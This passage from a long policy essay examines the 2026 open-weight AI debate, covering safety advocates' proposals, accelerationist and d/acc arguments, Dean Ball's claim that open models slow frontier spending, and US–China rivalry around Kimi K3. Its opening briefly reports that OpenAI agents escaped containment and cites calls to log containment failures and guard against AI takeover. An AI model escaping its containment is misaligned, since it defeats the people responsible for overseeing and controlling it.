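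In 2026 Bengio and Hinton both backed international institutions. Bengio said in April that Anthropic's Mythos showed why the world urgently needed them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). In a letter on 13 October, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global institution that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and log each failure to contain one (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). For Hinton this was at least a change of emphasis. Containment is as much a problem for closed models as for open ones, as OpenAI's escaped agents had shown.

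### Access without publication

Seger and colleagues wanted outsiders to keep access to powerful models. They looked for less risky ways to obtain each of the main benefits that people expect from open release.

One option was to release a model in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but through a programming interface, so that the developer would keep the weights and could still withdraw a version. If the developer had to add many protections during these stages, that would suggest that publishing the weights was risky, since attackers would remove those protections.

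Because researchers often need more than an ordinary interface, Seger and colleagues suggested special research interfaces that allow more fine-tuning, and "gated" downloads, in which the developer checks who is asking and marks each copy to trace leaks. The leak of Meta's first Llama had already shown the weakness of gated downloads. Seger and colleagues also proposed rewarding members of the public who report dangerous model behaviour. OpenAI had tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 reports for $20,000 in prizes, but the reports revealed few problems that its own testers had missed.

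Under all these arrangements, the company decides who gets access. It may favour friendly researchers, or influence what outsiders study by limiting what they can do with the model. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted an independent body to decide who gets access. They also admitted that interpretability research needs full or nearly full access to a model, so restrictions hinder it. In 2023 they considered this a small loss because the methods of the time could not yet handle the largest models, but the loss grows as the methods improve.

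Similar ideas returned in 2026. *Beyond the Binary* complained that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to release a model safely. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposed stricter conditions for more advanced models and suggested that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that releasing weights indiscriminately was not safe. It thought a safe release was possible, but that it depended on both the model and the world around it, including how ready defenders were.

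Such schemes suit an academic who wants to study a model for a few months, but they are much less useful to a clinic or start-up that wants a model no company can take away.

### From a halt to neutrality

Some safety advocates would stop the most advanced work altogether. A public statement from October 2025, reproduced by the blog reallyducksoup (2025), called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. It would also prevent the release of superintelligent models, since nobody could build them. A wider halt on frontier training would be hard to combine with open frontier weights, because anyone with enough computing power could continue training a published model in private. Alexander knew of a few proposals that would rule out open models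 in this way, and reported that their supporters all treated this as collateral damage.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, headed a section of *On Kimi K3* "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He saw no sign that Moonshot AI had built safeguards against misuse into the model, and thought it would be foolish to rely on them because "the worst person in the world" would remove them. But he put the chance that people would regret the release at only about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He worried much more about an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, which he expected by the end of 2026. He opposed the ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was weighing, though he would have considered keeping them out of critical infrastructure.

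Mowshowitz also quoted Dean Ball, who supported open-weight models while working on AI policy at the White House and later joined OpenAI. Ball had written in 2024 that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to publish, but was not there yet. By July 2026 he thought that day was approaching, unless there was a major technical breakthrough in safety. He thought Kimi K3 made the world "a bit more dangerous", but not enough for people to notice.

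On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had not signed the industry letter. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called models without dangerous abilities a public good.

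Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so publishing weights or withholding them made no difference. He also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights potentially increased these risks, but that banning American companies from using them would not help, because attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

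He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the leading American models with fewer chips. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The testing would have to be worldwide to work, and he thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. He doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

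Only the testing directly affects whether a developer may publish a model. If testers found that a closed model gave dangerous help with hacking, a company could still sell access to it behind filters and monitoring, but a developer of open weights would not have that option. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that failed. Alexander called the statement ambiguous because it supported open models without dangerous abilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

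In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition, but because Anthropic and Z.ai are competitors, there is good reason for someone else to do the testing.

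Alexander was neutral on open weights. He doubted they would last, but preferred to let events settle the matter and save political effort for the danger of AI takeover. He reported that most AI safety organisations had also "remained quietly neutral", and he knew of none that had made opposition to open weights central to its campaigning, though he admitted he might have missed some.

### The pace of development comes first

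On 28 July 2026, one day after Amodei's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it.

The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

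The letter does not mention open weights. OpenAI endorsed it and also signed the industry letter in favour of open models, so at least one company saw no conflict between the two. The omission is weak evidence of what safety advocates think, because not every signatory is a safety advocate and the letter was worded to attract as many people as possible. Together with Alexander's report, though, it suggests that many safety advocates care more about how fast frontier AI advances than about who can download frontier models.

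Safety advocates who thought the letter too weak also pressed for more action on frontier AI itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, objected to the letter's mild language. He wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it like that. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for the leading companies to pace development together. They thought coordinated action was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

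If the leading companies paused for six months and the developers of open models did not, the open models could catch up, and the months of warning that Lambert and Alexander both count on would disappear. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to include companies such as Moonshot AI, or the governments that regulate them.

### Their answer on concentrated power

Safety advocates often agree with open-source researchers that concentrated power is dangerous. Seger and colleagues saw "very good reasons" to spread influence over AI beyond the major companies. But they thought publishing weights would spread that influence less than supporters hoped, because people use "democratising AI" to mean four different things: letting more people develop AI, use it, profit from it or govern it.

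They found that open release does most for development, although few outsiders can afford to work at the frontier. It also helps people adapt models to their own needs and lets other businesses keep more of the profit. But the original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire from a community that already knows its tools. Open release does least for governance, since the public gets almost no say in how companies build AI, and companies still decide on everyone's behalf whether to publish.

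For governance, Seger and colleagues proposed that citizens deliberate on the most important decisions, that large AI companies adopt democratic structures such as elected boards, and that democratic governments regulate those companies. To distribute profits, they suggested taxes or advance promises by companies to give away extraordinary gains. They also argued that people can benefit from an AI without holding a copy. For example, a laboratory could keep a drug-discovery model under close control and make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them.

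This is a good answer to anyone who thinks open weights are enough to share power, which Lambert had not claimed either. It is a weaker answer to Howard's worry about the staff who hold the full model. An elected board might restrain the staff, but outsiders still could not inspect the model or build a rival from it. The proposed checks also have to be set up before they can restrain anyone. Public criticism made Anthropic drop its policy of silently worsening some users' answers, but criticism is a much less dependable check than a regulator with legal powers.

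A coordinated slowdown could make the problem worse. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledged that such a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Agreements among the largest firms in a market draw scrutiny under competition law because the firms can use them to keep rivals out.

Some safety advocates now give this drawback considerable weight. In October 2026 Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. Alexander thought people could stay independent of AI companies without open weights, but that the ways to do so were "fewer and harder".

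Safety advocates rest much of their case on the fact that nobody can take back a release, but power can be just as hard to take back. Amodei himself most fears a government that uses AI to make its superiority permanent, and a company that kept the strongest models to itself for long enough might also become impossible to dislodge.

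## The accelerationists' case, and whether open models speed AI up

Accelerationists also worry about lasting power, but mostly in the hands of people who want to restrain technology. Many are enthusiastic about open-weight models. In July 2026 Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, told them they were supporting the wrong side, arguing that open models slow AI down.

### Growth, markets and the "will of the universe"

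Someone posting as Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a March 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that e/acc's founders had bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

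Jezos had worked in physics, and the founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings. On their account, the universe favours life because life does this well, intelligence because it helps life find resources, and capitalism because markets direct resources to the organisations that use them best. They want to speed this process up, which they call following the "will of the universe".

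Jezos and bayeslord base their argument against regulation on a theorem from biology. Ronald Fisher's theorem links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies among its members. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that the more different things people try, the sooner a society finds out what works. In their view, regulators reduce that variety and rely on a picture of the economy that is far too simple to predict what regulations will do. So when a new technology appears, they would let the market find uses for it.

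The physics adds little to this, because even if the universe did favour larger civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should. One reader of the *Notes* compared the reasoning to a doctor refusing to treat a patient's cancer because her dead body would return useful nutrients to the soil. The argument from variety is better, and economists have made versions of it without using thermodynamics. But trial and error only works if a society survives its errors, and safety advocates doubt that it would survive errors with the most powerful AI.

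Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because population growth and natural resources have limits. He also argues that AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down leads to deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle and central planning, but also monopolies and cartels. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) called his attack on regulation bolder and brasher than anything Silicon Valley had heard for years.

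Andreessen listed Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", but he doesn't share all their views. The *Notes* state no particular loyalty to biological life and predict that intelligence will move to other materials as it spreads to the stars. Andreessen maintains that the machines work for people.

Andreessen's point about lives is serious. If AI would lead to cures sooner, some people would die because of a delay, even though nobody can name them. But the calculation also has to include the people AI might kill, and Andreessen estimates neither number.

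### Why many of them back open models

Neither founding text discusses open-source AI. Accelerationists' reasons for supporting it are easier to find in the policy writing of Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and in the arguments made in July 2026.

One reason is competition. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for a16z, that open models lower prices and keep a few large companies from dominating the market. In July, when officials in Washington considered banning Chinese models, founders and investors objected that a ban would give more power to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026). That month Ben Horowitz, a16z's other founder, discussed the same fear of a few dominant laboratories on the firm's podcast (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026,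 *Ben Horowitz*).

Start-ups benefit more directly, because they avoid the cost of training and need not depend on one supplier. Ramaswamy and Perault want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. They also warn against "bans in disguise", such as a law that required developers to revoke a licence, which open-source licences do not allow. a16z has money at stake. Its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers. The firm's argument may still be right, but a policy that is good for start-ups does not necessarily make AI advance faster.

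Open models are also hard for any government to control, and Ball suspected that this was their real attraction for accelerationists, whom he compared to the hill peoples in James Scott's book *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Scott Alexander, who is not an accelerationist, saw some of the same appeal. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and that without them people might end up as "corporate serfs".

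The difficulty of controlling open models also gives accelerationists an argument against regulating closed ones. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, pointed to the arrival of Kimi K3 to make this argument. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he argued that American rules could give Chinese developers an opening, since those rules would not bind them.

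None of this commits an accelerationist to openness, and Andreessen's manifesto can be used to argue either side. He measures abundance by falling prices, and open models push prices down. But he also says that profits are the incentive to produce anything, and open models cut into the profits of frontier companies. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. Andreessen takes this as proof that innovation is generous, but it could also be a reason to protect the creators' 2%. Someone who wanted only to have the most powerful AI as soon as possible could consistently want every frontier model closed.

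### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it did great harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies and required unusual care. He also doubted that the profit motive alone would direct investment to the right inventions.

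Buterin proposed "d/acc", which would speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attack them. Vaccines and software that repairs security flaws are plausible examples. The "d" stands for defensive, but also decentralised or differential, and the d/acc research group adds democratic. The update, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), kept all these meanings. By then d/acc had attracted some investors. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin advertised a programme that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a defensive business to start, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

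Buterin thought accelerationists and safety advocates both had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as Unchained quotes him. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a licensing scheme that leaves frontier AI to a few companies and to an unregulated race that one company wins.

The aims that the "d" in d/acc stands for can conflict when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication decentralises power, but it also gives attackers the model. If defenders would gain more from it than attackers, both decentralisation and defence favour release. If the model could help someone make a pathogen that nobody can yet treat, decentralisation is still a reason to release it, but defence is a reason to wait. A supporter of d/acc would therefore have to judge each model separately, considering how well prepared the world is.

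### Two kinds of speed

Ball published his post on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and onusoz (2026) reposted it in full. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex". Capex, or capital expenditure, here means mostly spending on data centres and the chips inside them.

When others challenged him, Ball distinguished between the speed of adoption and the speed of development, according to cloudmagazin (2026). He thought that open models did about as much as closed ones to get capable AI to people quickly, but that they slowed improvement in the best models. A company has little reason to spend billions on a lead if somebody will soon give away a model just as good.

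Lambert agreed with Ball about the frontier. He wrote in Interconnects that open models leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest, and that they lower investors' estimates of those developers' eventual value, which makes it harder for them to raise money. But he expected open models to speed up diffusion, because they make AI of a given quality cheaper and let businesses adapt it to their own work. He did not expect this to happen quickly, since building a specialised system for almost every business takes a long time.

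Lambert considered the combination good for society. A slower frontier would give people more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring, and more people would have a say in how AI develops. Safety advocates who want to pace frontier development have the same reason to welcome a slowdown. If Ball is right, open models would give them some of what they want, although nobody could control the slowdown and attackers would have the models too.

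Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter that openness also pushes the frontier forward, because everyone can build on a released model, which helps rivals catch up. He believed this effect had been important in the past. He agreed that openness reduces the reward for innovation, and thought this would probably outweigh the help to rivals if a government forced every frontier developer to publish. He was less definite about the present, when the leading companies can keep their best models closed.

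In a sarcastic comment added to the repost, onusoz made a similar point, writing that nothing slows progress as much as "open sharing of knowledge and science". But sharing knowledge is different from sharing weights. Lambert describes a method for making models more efficient, which academics helped develop and which appeared in late 2024. By mid-2026, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had used versions of it in their models. Developers can learn such a method from a paper, so its spread shows the value of publishing research more than that of publishing weights.

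### From an open release to the next training run

Ball's claim about the frontier depends on a chain of causes:

1. An open-weight model comes close to the best closed models at work people pay for.
2. Customers switch to it, or stay with a closed model only because its developer cuts the price.
3. The closed developer makes less gross profit, which is what remains of its sales after the cost of running the model.
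4. The developer has less of its own money for training, and investors who now expect lower profits contribute less.
5. The next frontier model arrives later, or is weaker, than it would have been.

Much depends on how customers respond. Suppose a closed developer has sales of $40 billion a year, spends $10 billion running its models, and spends half its gross profit on training. Competition from an open model then forces it to cut prices by 40%.

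| Invented figures, in billions of dollars a year | Before | Price cut, same use | Price cut, use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| Cost of running the models | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Gross profit | 30 | 14 | 28 |
| Half of gross profit, spent on training | 15 | 7 | 14 |

If use stays the same, a 40% price cut removes more than half of the training budget, because running the model costs the same as before. If the lower price doubles use, the budget almost recovers, and people get twice as much AI. Use would have to grow to about 2.14 times its earlier level to restore the budget completely.

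Outside investors could matter more than any of this. Suppose they had also been contributing $30 billion a year, and the price cut frightened them into halving that. The developer would lose $15 billion a year in investment, more than the $8 billion in profit it lost when use stayed the same. If investors instead decided that the developer had to spend more to regain the lead, they might contribute more than before, and frontier development would speed up.

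Customers were slow to switch to open models in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, and open models usually matched them on standard tests within three to six months. Yet closed models handled 80% of the tokens, the fragments of text companies use to measure usage, and took more than 95% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue couldn't tell whether customers stayed with closed models because of habit, trust, the trouble of switching or something else.

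They estimated that customers across the market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on the tests. Ramaswamy and Perault cite this saving as a benefit of openness. Ball could cite it for his own side, since closed developers would no longer receive that money.

Customers have since moved toward open models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter. Revenue may not have shifted as far. If closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9% of the tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market, since it handled just under 1% of the total in Nagle and Yue's study and its customers can switch models unusually easily.

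In a June 2026 essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that people who depend on AI to write software would always pay for the best model, and that he would pay $2,000 a month himself. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion each within five to ten years. In July he still expected them to be among the world's most valuable companies, even though open models would greatly reduce their possible margins. So he agrees with Ball about the direction of the effect but thinks it is limited.

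Published figures on profits are hard to compare. The venture capital firm Wing estimated in *Kimi* (2026) that closed developers keep more than 80% of what they charge for API access after running costs, while companies that run open models for customers keep about 40–45%. But Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, puts OpenAI's adjusted gross margin at 33% in 2025, down from 40%, and its loss in the first half of that year at $13.5 billion. The difference in scope may explain much of the gap, since Wing's estimate covers only API sales and Dubach's margin covers the whole company. A company losing that much does not pay for its training out of profits, so the part of Ball's argument about investors' expectations mattered more for OpenAI in 2025.

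Stock prices are weak evidence of those expectations. Mowshowitz noted that Google's shares fell 4.4% and Nvidia's more than 2% on the day Kimi K3 caused a stir. Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed models, so a fall in its share price might mean investors expected less spending on AI overall. But many things affect a single day's trading, and Mowshowitz thought the much larger panic over DeepSeek in 2025 had made little sense.

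Better evidence would come from closed developers' prices, sales and running costs for each kind of work, before and after a strong open release. Researchers could compare work the open model does well, such as routine programming, with work where it still lags. Looking only at prices before and after would mislead them, because AI gets cheaper anyway. Dubach cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance typically falls 50-fold in a year. To test the rest of the chain, researchers would also need training budgets and the forecasts companies show investors. Until someone has these data, Ball's mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how strong it is.

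*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) replies to Ball on economic grounds and accuses him of inconsistency. It argues that if customers will pay for the best model, free substitutes do not threaten it, and if they won't, the model is not worth its price to them. This reply ignores how long a lead lasts. Customers might pay for a lead that lasts six months when the developer needs eighteen to recover its costs, in which case no developer could afford to advance the frontier even though customers value it. The capability lag therefore matters to Ball's argument as well as to Lambert's, and the shorter it gets, the stronger Ball's argument becomes.

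### Would the state end up paying?

Ball also warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". He argued that if nobody can make money from frontier models, the state will have to provide them as public infrastructure, a prospect he called "a dystopian hellscape". He said that while he worked in government, many self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away.

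Stout answered that "a commodity is not communism". Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. That definition doesn't require the state to supply it. Private companies help pay for the free operating system Linux because they make money from products built on it, including Android phones and cloud computing. Mowshowitz considered a similar example and doubted that companies could recover today's level of spending on AI this way. A company will give away a model that costs billions only if it earns billions from something the model helps sell.

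Ball's story about the lobbyists fits what a16z has published. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls central planning "a doom loop". Less than three years later, Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for his firm, ask for a national institute to give researchers and start-ups affordable computing power, and for more public funding of open-source research. Mowshowitz considers this sort of request hypocritical. But subsidising computing for newcomers is very different from having the state supply everyone's AI, and Lambert thought the comparison with communism was wrong.

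Many critics dismissed Ball's post because his employer competes with open models, but his record makes their suspicion of his motives look weak. In 2024 he praised the "staggering civilizational victory" that America won through open software, and in July he told his critics that he stood by those words. In an earlier conversation for Interconnects, he also guessed that growing government pressure on AI companies would be "profoundly good" for open weights in the long run.

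### Allies against the same law

Accelerationists and open-source researchers can look like one movement when they oppose the same bill, as they did with California's SB 1047 in 2024. Ramaswamy and Perault objected that the bill would have made developers guard against harmful modification of their models and try to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Developers who have published their weights can't control how others modify a model or whether its actions remain traceable. Howard had made much the same complaint about liability.

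The alliance would come under strain if lawmakers exempted open-weight models from the bill but still required safety tests for closed frontier models. That would remove the researchers' main objection. Lambert might even support the new version, since he wants independent testing and would accept a slower frontier. Jezos and bayeslord would have nearly as much reason to oppose it as before, because it would still let officials decide which experiments companies may try.

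A law requiring every developer to describe its training data would greatly help researchers who want to know where a model learned its behaviour. A committed accelerationist would see it as another top-down mandate. Ramaswamy and Perault are more moderate than the manifesto on this point. They do not rule out disclosure rules, but they want the duty to fall on whoever originally trained the model, because a start-up that adapts someone else's model may not have the information.

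The two groups would also react differently if a closed model made a great scientific discovery. An accelerationist could celebrate without reservation, but an open-source researcher would want to know how the model had done it and would be unable to inspect the model to find out.

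## Open models as a national asset: the United States, China and the industry letter of 2026

Accelerationists and open-source researchers want models published for their own reasons, and governments have added another, which is that a country may gain influence abroad if everyone else builds on its models. Officials in Washington and Beijing accept some version of this argument. But when American companies began building on Chinese models, members of the US Congress described China's influence as a threat.

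### How a free model could bring influence

Engineers who adopt a model write software around it, publish adapted versions and learn its quirks, which makes it the easier choice for the next engineer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements that bring in more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face.

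Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that companies using Qwen might buy more from Chinese cloud providers, and that people who build on Chinese technology might view China more favorably. A model also carries some of the values of whoever trained it. Chinese developers build some political discipline into their models before release, and it stays in the weights unless someone trains it out.

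Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects open models to influence other countries' rules as well. In a June 2026 article, Zhang and a co-author argued that countries receiving open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them (partial translation in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). They call this "using technology to carry rules" and think it will work better than exporting rules alone.

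However, a developer that releases open weights gives up its strongest source of leverage. A company that sells a closed model can cut off a customer or a whole country, but the developer of an open model can only threaten to withhold the next version. There is plenty of evidence that countries have adopted Chinese models, including examples from Cheung and Wang, but they give no example of a country that changed its rules as a result, so Zhang's claim about rules is still a prediction.

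### From the AI Action Plan to Kimi K3

The Trump administration adopted the strategic argument as policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, so the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values". Developers would still decide whether to release their models openly. The government would make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain and encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. It would also test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions.

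Over the next year Chinese companies did more than American ones to supply the world's open models. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* explains the appeal by estimating that users get about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that by mid-July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use.

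Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding, or building the parts of a website or app that people see. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) called this a first for a Chinese model. Developers compared results without knowing which model had produced them, so the ranking is decent evidence of frontend coding ability, but it shows less about the abilities that worry governments most. Axios contrasted K3's scores with Dario Amodei's remark in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. But Webster cites an American and British government analysis that rated the offensive hacking abilities of recent Chinese models, including K3, significantly behind those of the best American ones.

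*Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building K3 by distilling an American model. In April, a White House memorandum had described Chinese distillation as a series of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weaker evidence of Chinese research strength than it looks, though it would be just as useful to a company choosing a model.

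After K3, China led the market in open models, although the administration's plan called for American leadership. Some officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models, while Sacks publicly advocated for open weights.

### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to share an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About 25 companies had signed it, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Although both sell mostly closed models, Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Intel, SpaceX, Mozilla and EleutherAI, but Anthropic had not.

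The signatories argue that the United States will lead in AI more by spreading it through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than by having the single best model. Open weights help because an organisation can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. They also make suppliers of models, chips and cloud services compete, and they let customers keep control of their data and anything they build on a model.

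The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights, and versions modified by others are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits closed models better than open ones, which a developer cannot withdraw after somebody demonstrates the harm.

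The signatories ask the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use to improve and test models, from unlawful extraction, which the signatories would handle through narrower legal and commercial measures. Much of this repeats the AI Action Plan of a year earlier. The main difference was that some officials were by then considering restrictions.

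The letter does not mention China, although Chinese companies made most of the models threatened with restriction. A rule that left all open models unrestricted would protect Kimi K3 as well as its American competitors. Signing did not commit a company to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI endorsed American leadership in open weights while keeping their best models closed.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

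Chinese developers are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much computing power as America and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. They also report that America's four biggest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's spent less than $40 billion. A company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers and other cloud companies supply the machines. The company gives up some revenue but becomes better known, which helps it find investors and staff.

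Openness also lets Chinese companies reach foreign customers who distrust them. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but chose openness after DeepSeek succeeded with R1. Li Zixuan, its product director, told an interviewer that Zhipu could not enter the American market any other way because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's own servers. Li expected Zhipu to earn money later, because "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it."

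The Chinese government has further reasons to approve of open models. Published weights let domestic chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, which weakens the advantage Nvidia has because so much AI software runs on its chips. Liang said that four Huawei chips were needed to match one of Nvidia's, so better tuning would help. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds the motive of undercutting the revenue of American frontier companies. On this view, the lost investment that Dean Ball describes would be an intended effect.

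Cheung and Wang also think that open weights serve Chinese security, because government offices, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. But an army needs only a copy of the weights, which a Chinese developer could supply without publishing them, so security explains why Beijing wants strong domestic models better than it explains why Beijing allows their public release.

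Diplomacy explains more of China's support for open models. In July, 29 countries, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, agreed in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Cheung and Wang compare this with the development bank that Beijing set up about a decade earlier, except that countries can already download the models without the negotiation that each bank loan requires.

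Some Chinese companies have kept models closed. ByteDance does not release the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside companies that run the model to pay it a share of their revenue. Webster thinks Alibaba probably kept the Qwen 3.6 version closed for business reasons, since a closed model can attract customers to its large cloud business.

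### Whether Beijing will tighten

On 17 July, the day after the K3 announcement, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster disputes some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was about openness, but the second was a call to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

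Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing change course, because the state already monitors online communication closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack on Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model had helped someone develop a pathogen, would be more likely to do so. Even then, officials might demand better safeguards instead of ending open release. Several Chinese experts also told him that they expect American companies to meet any new danger first because their models are ahead, which is Lambert's argument for a lag from the Chinese side.

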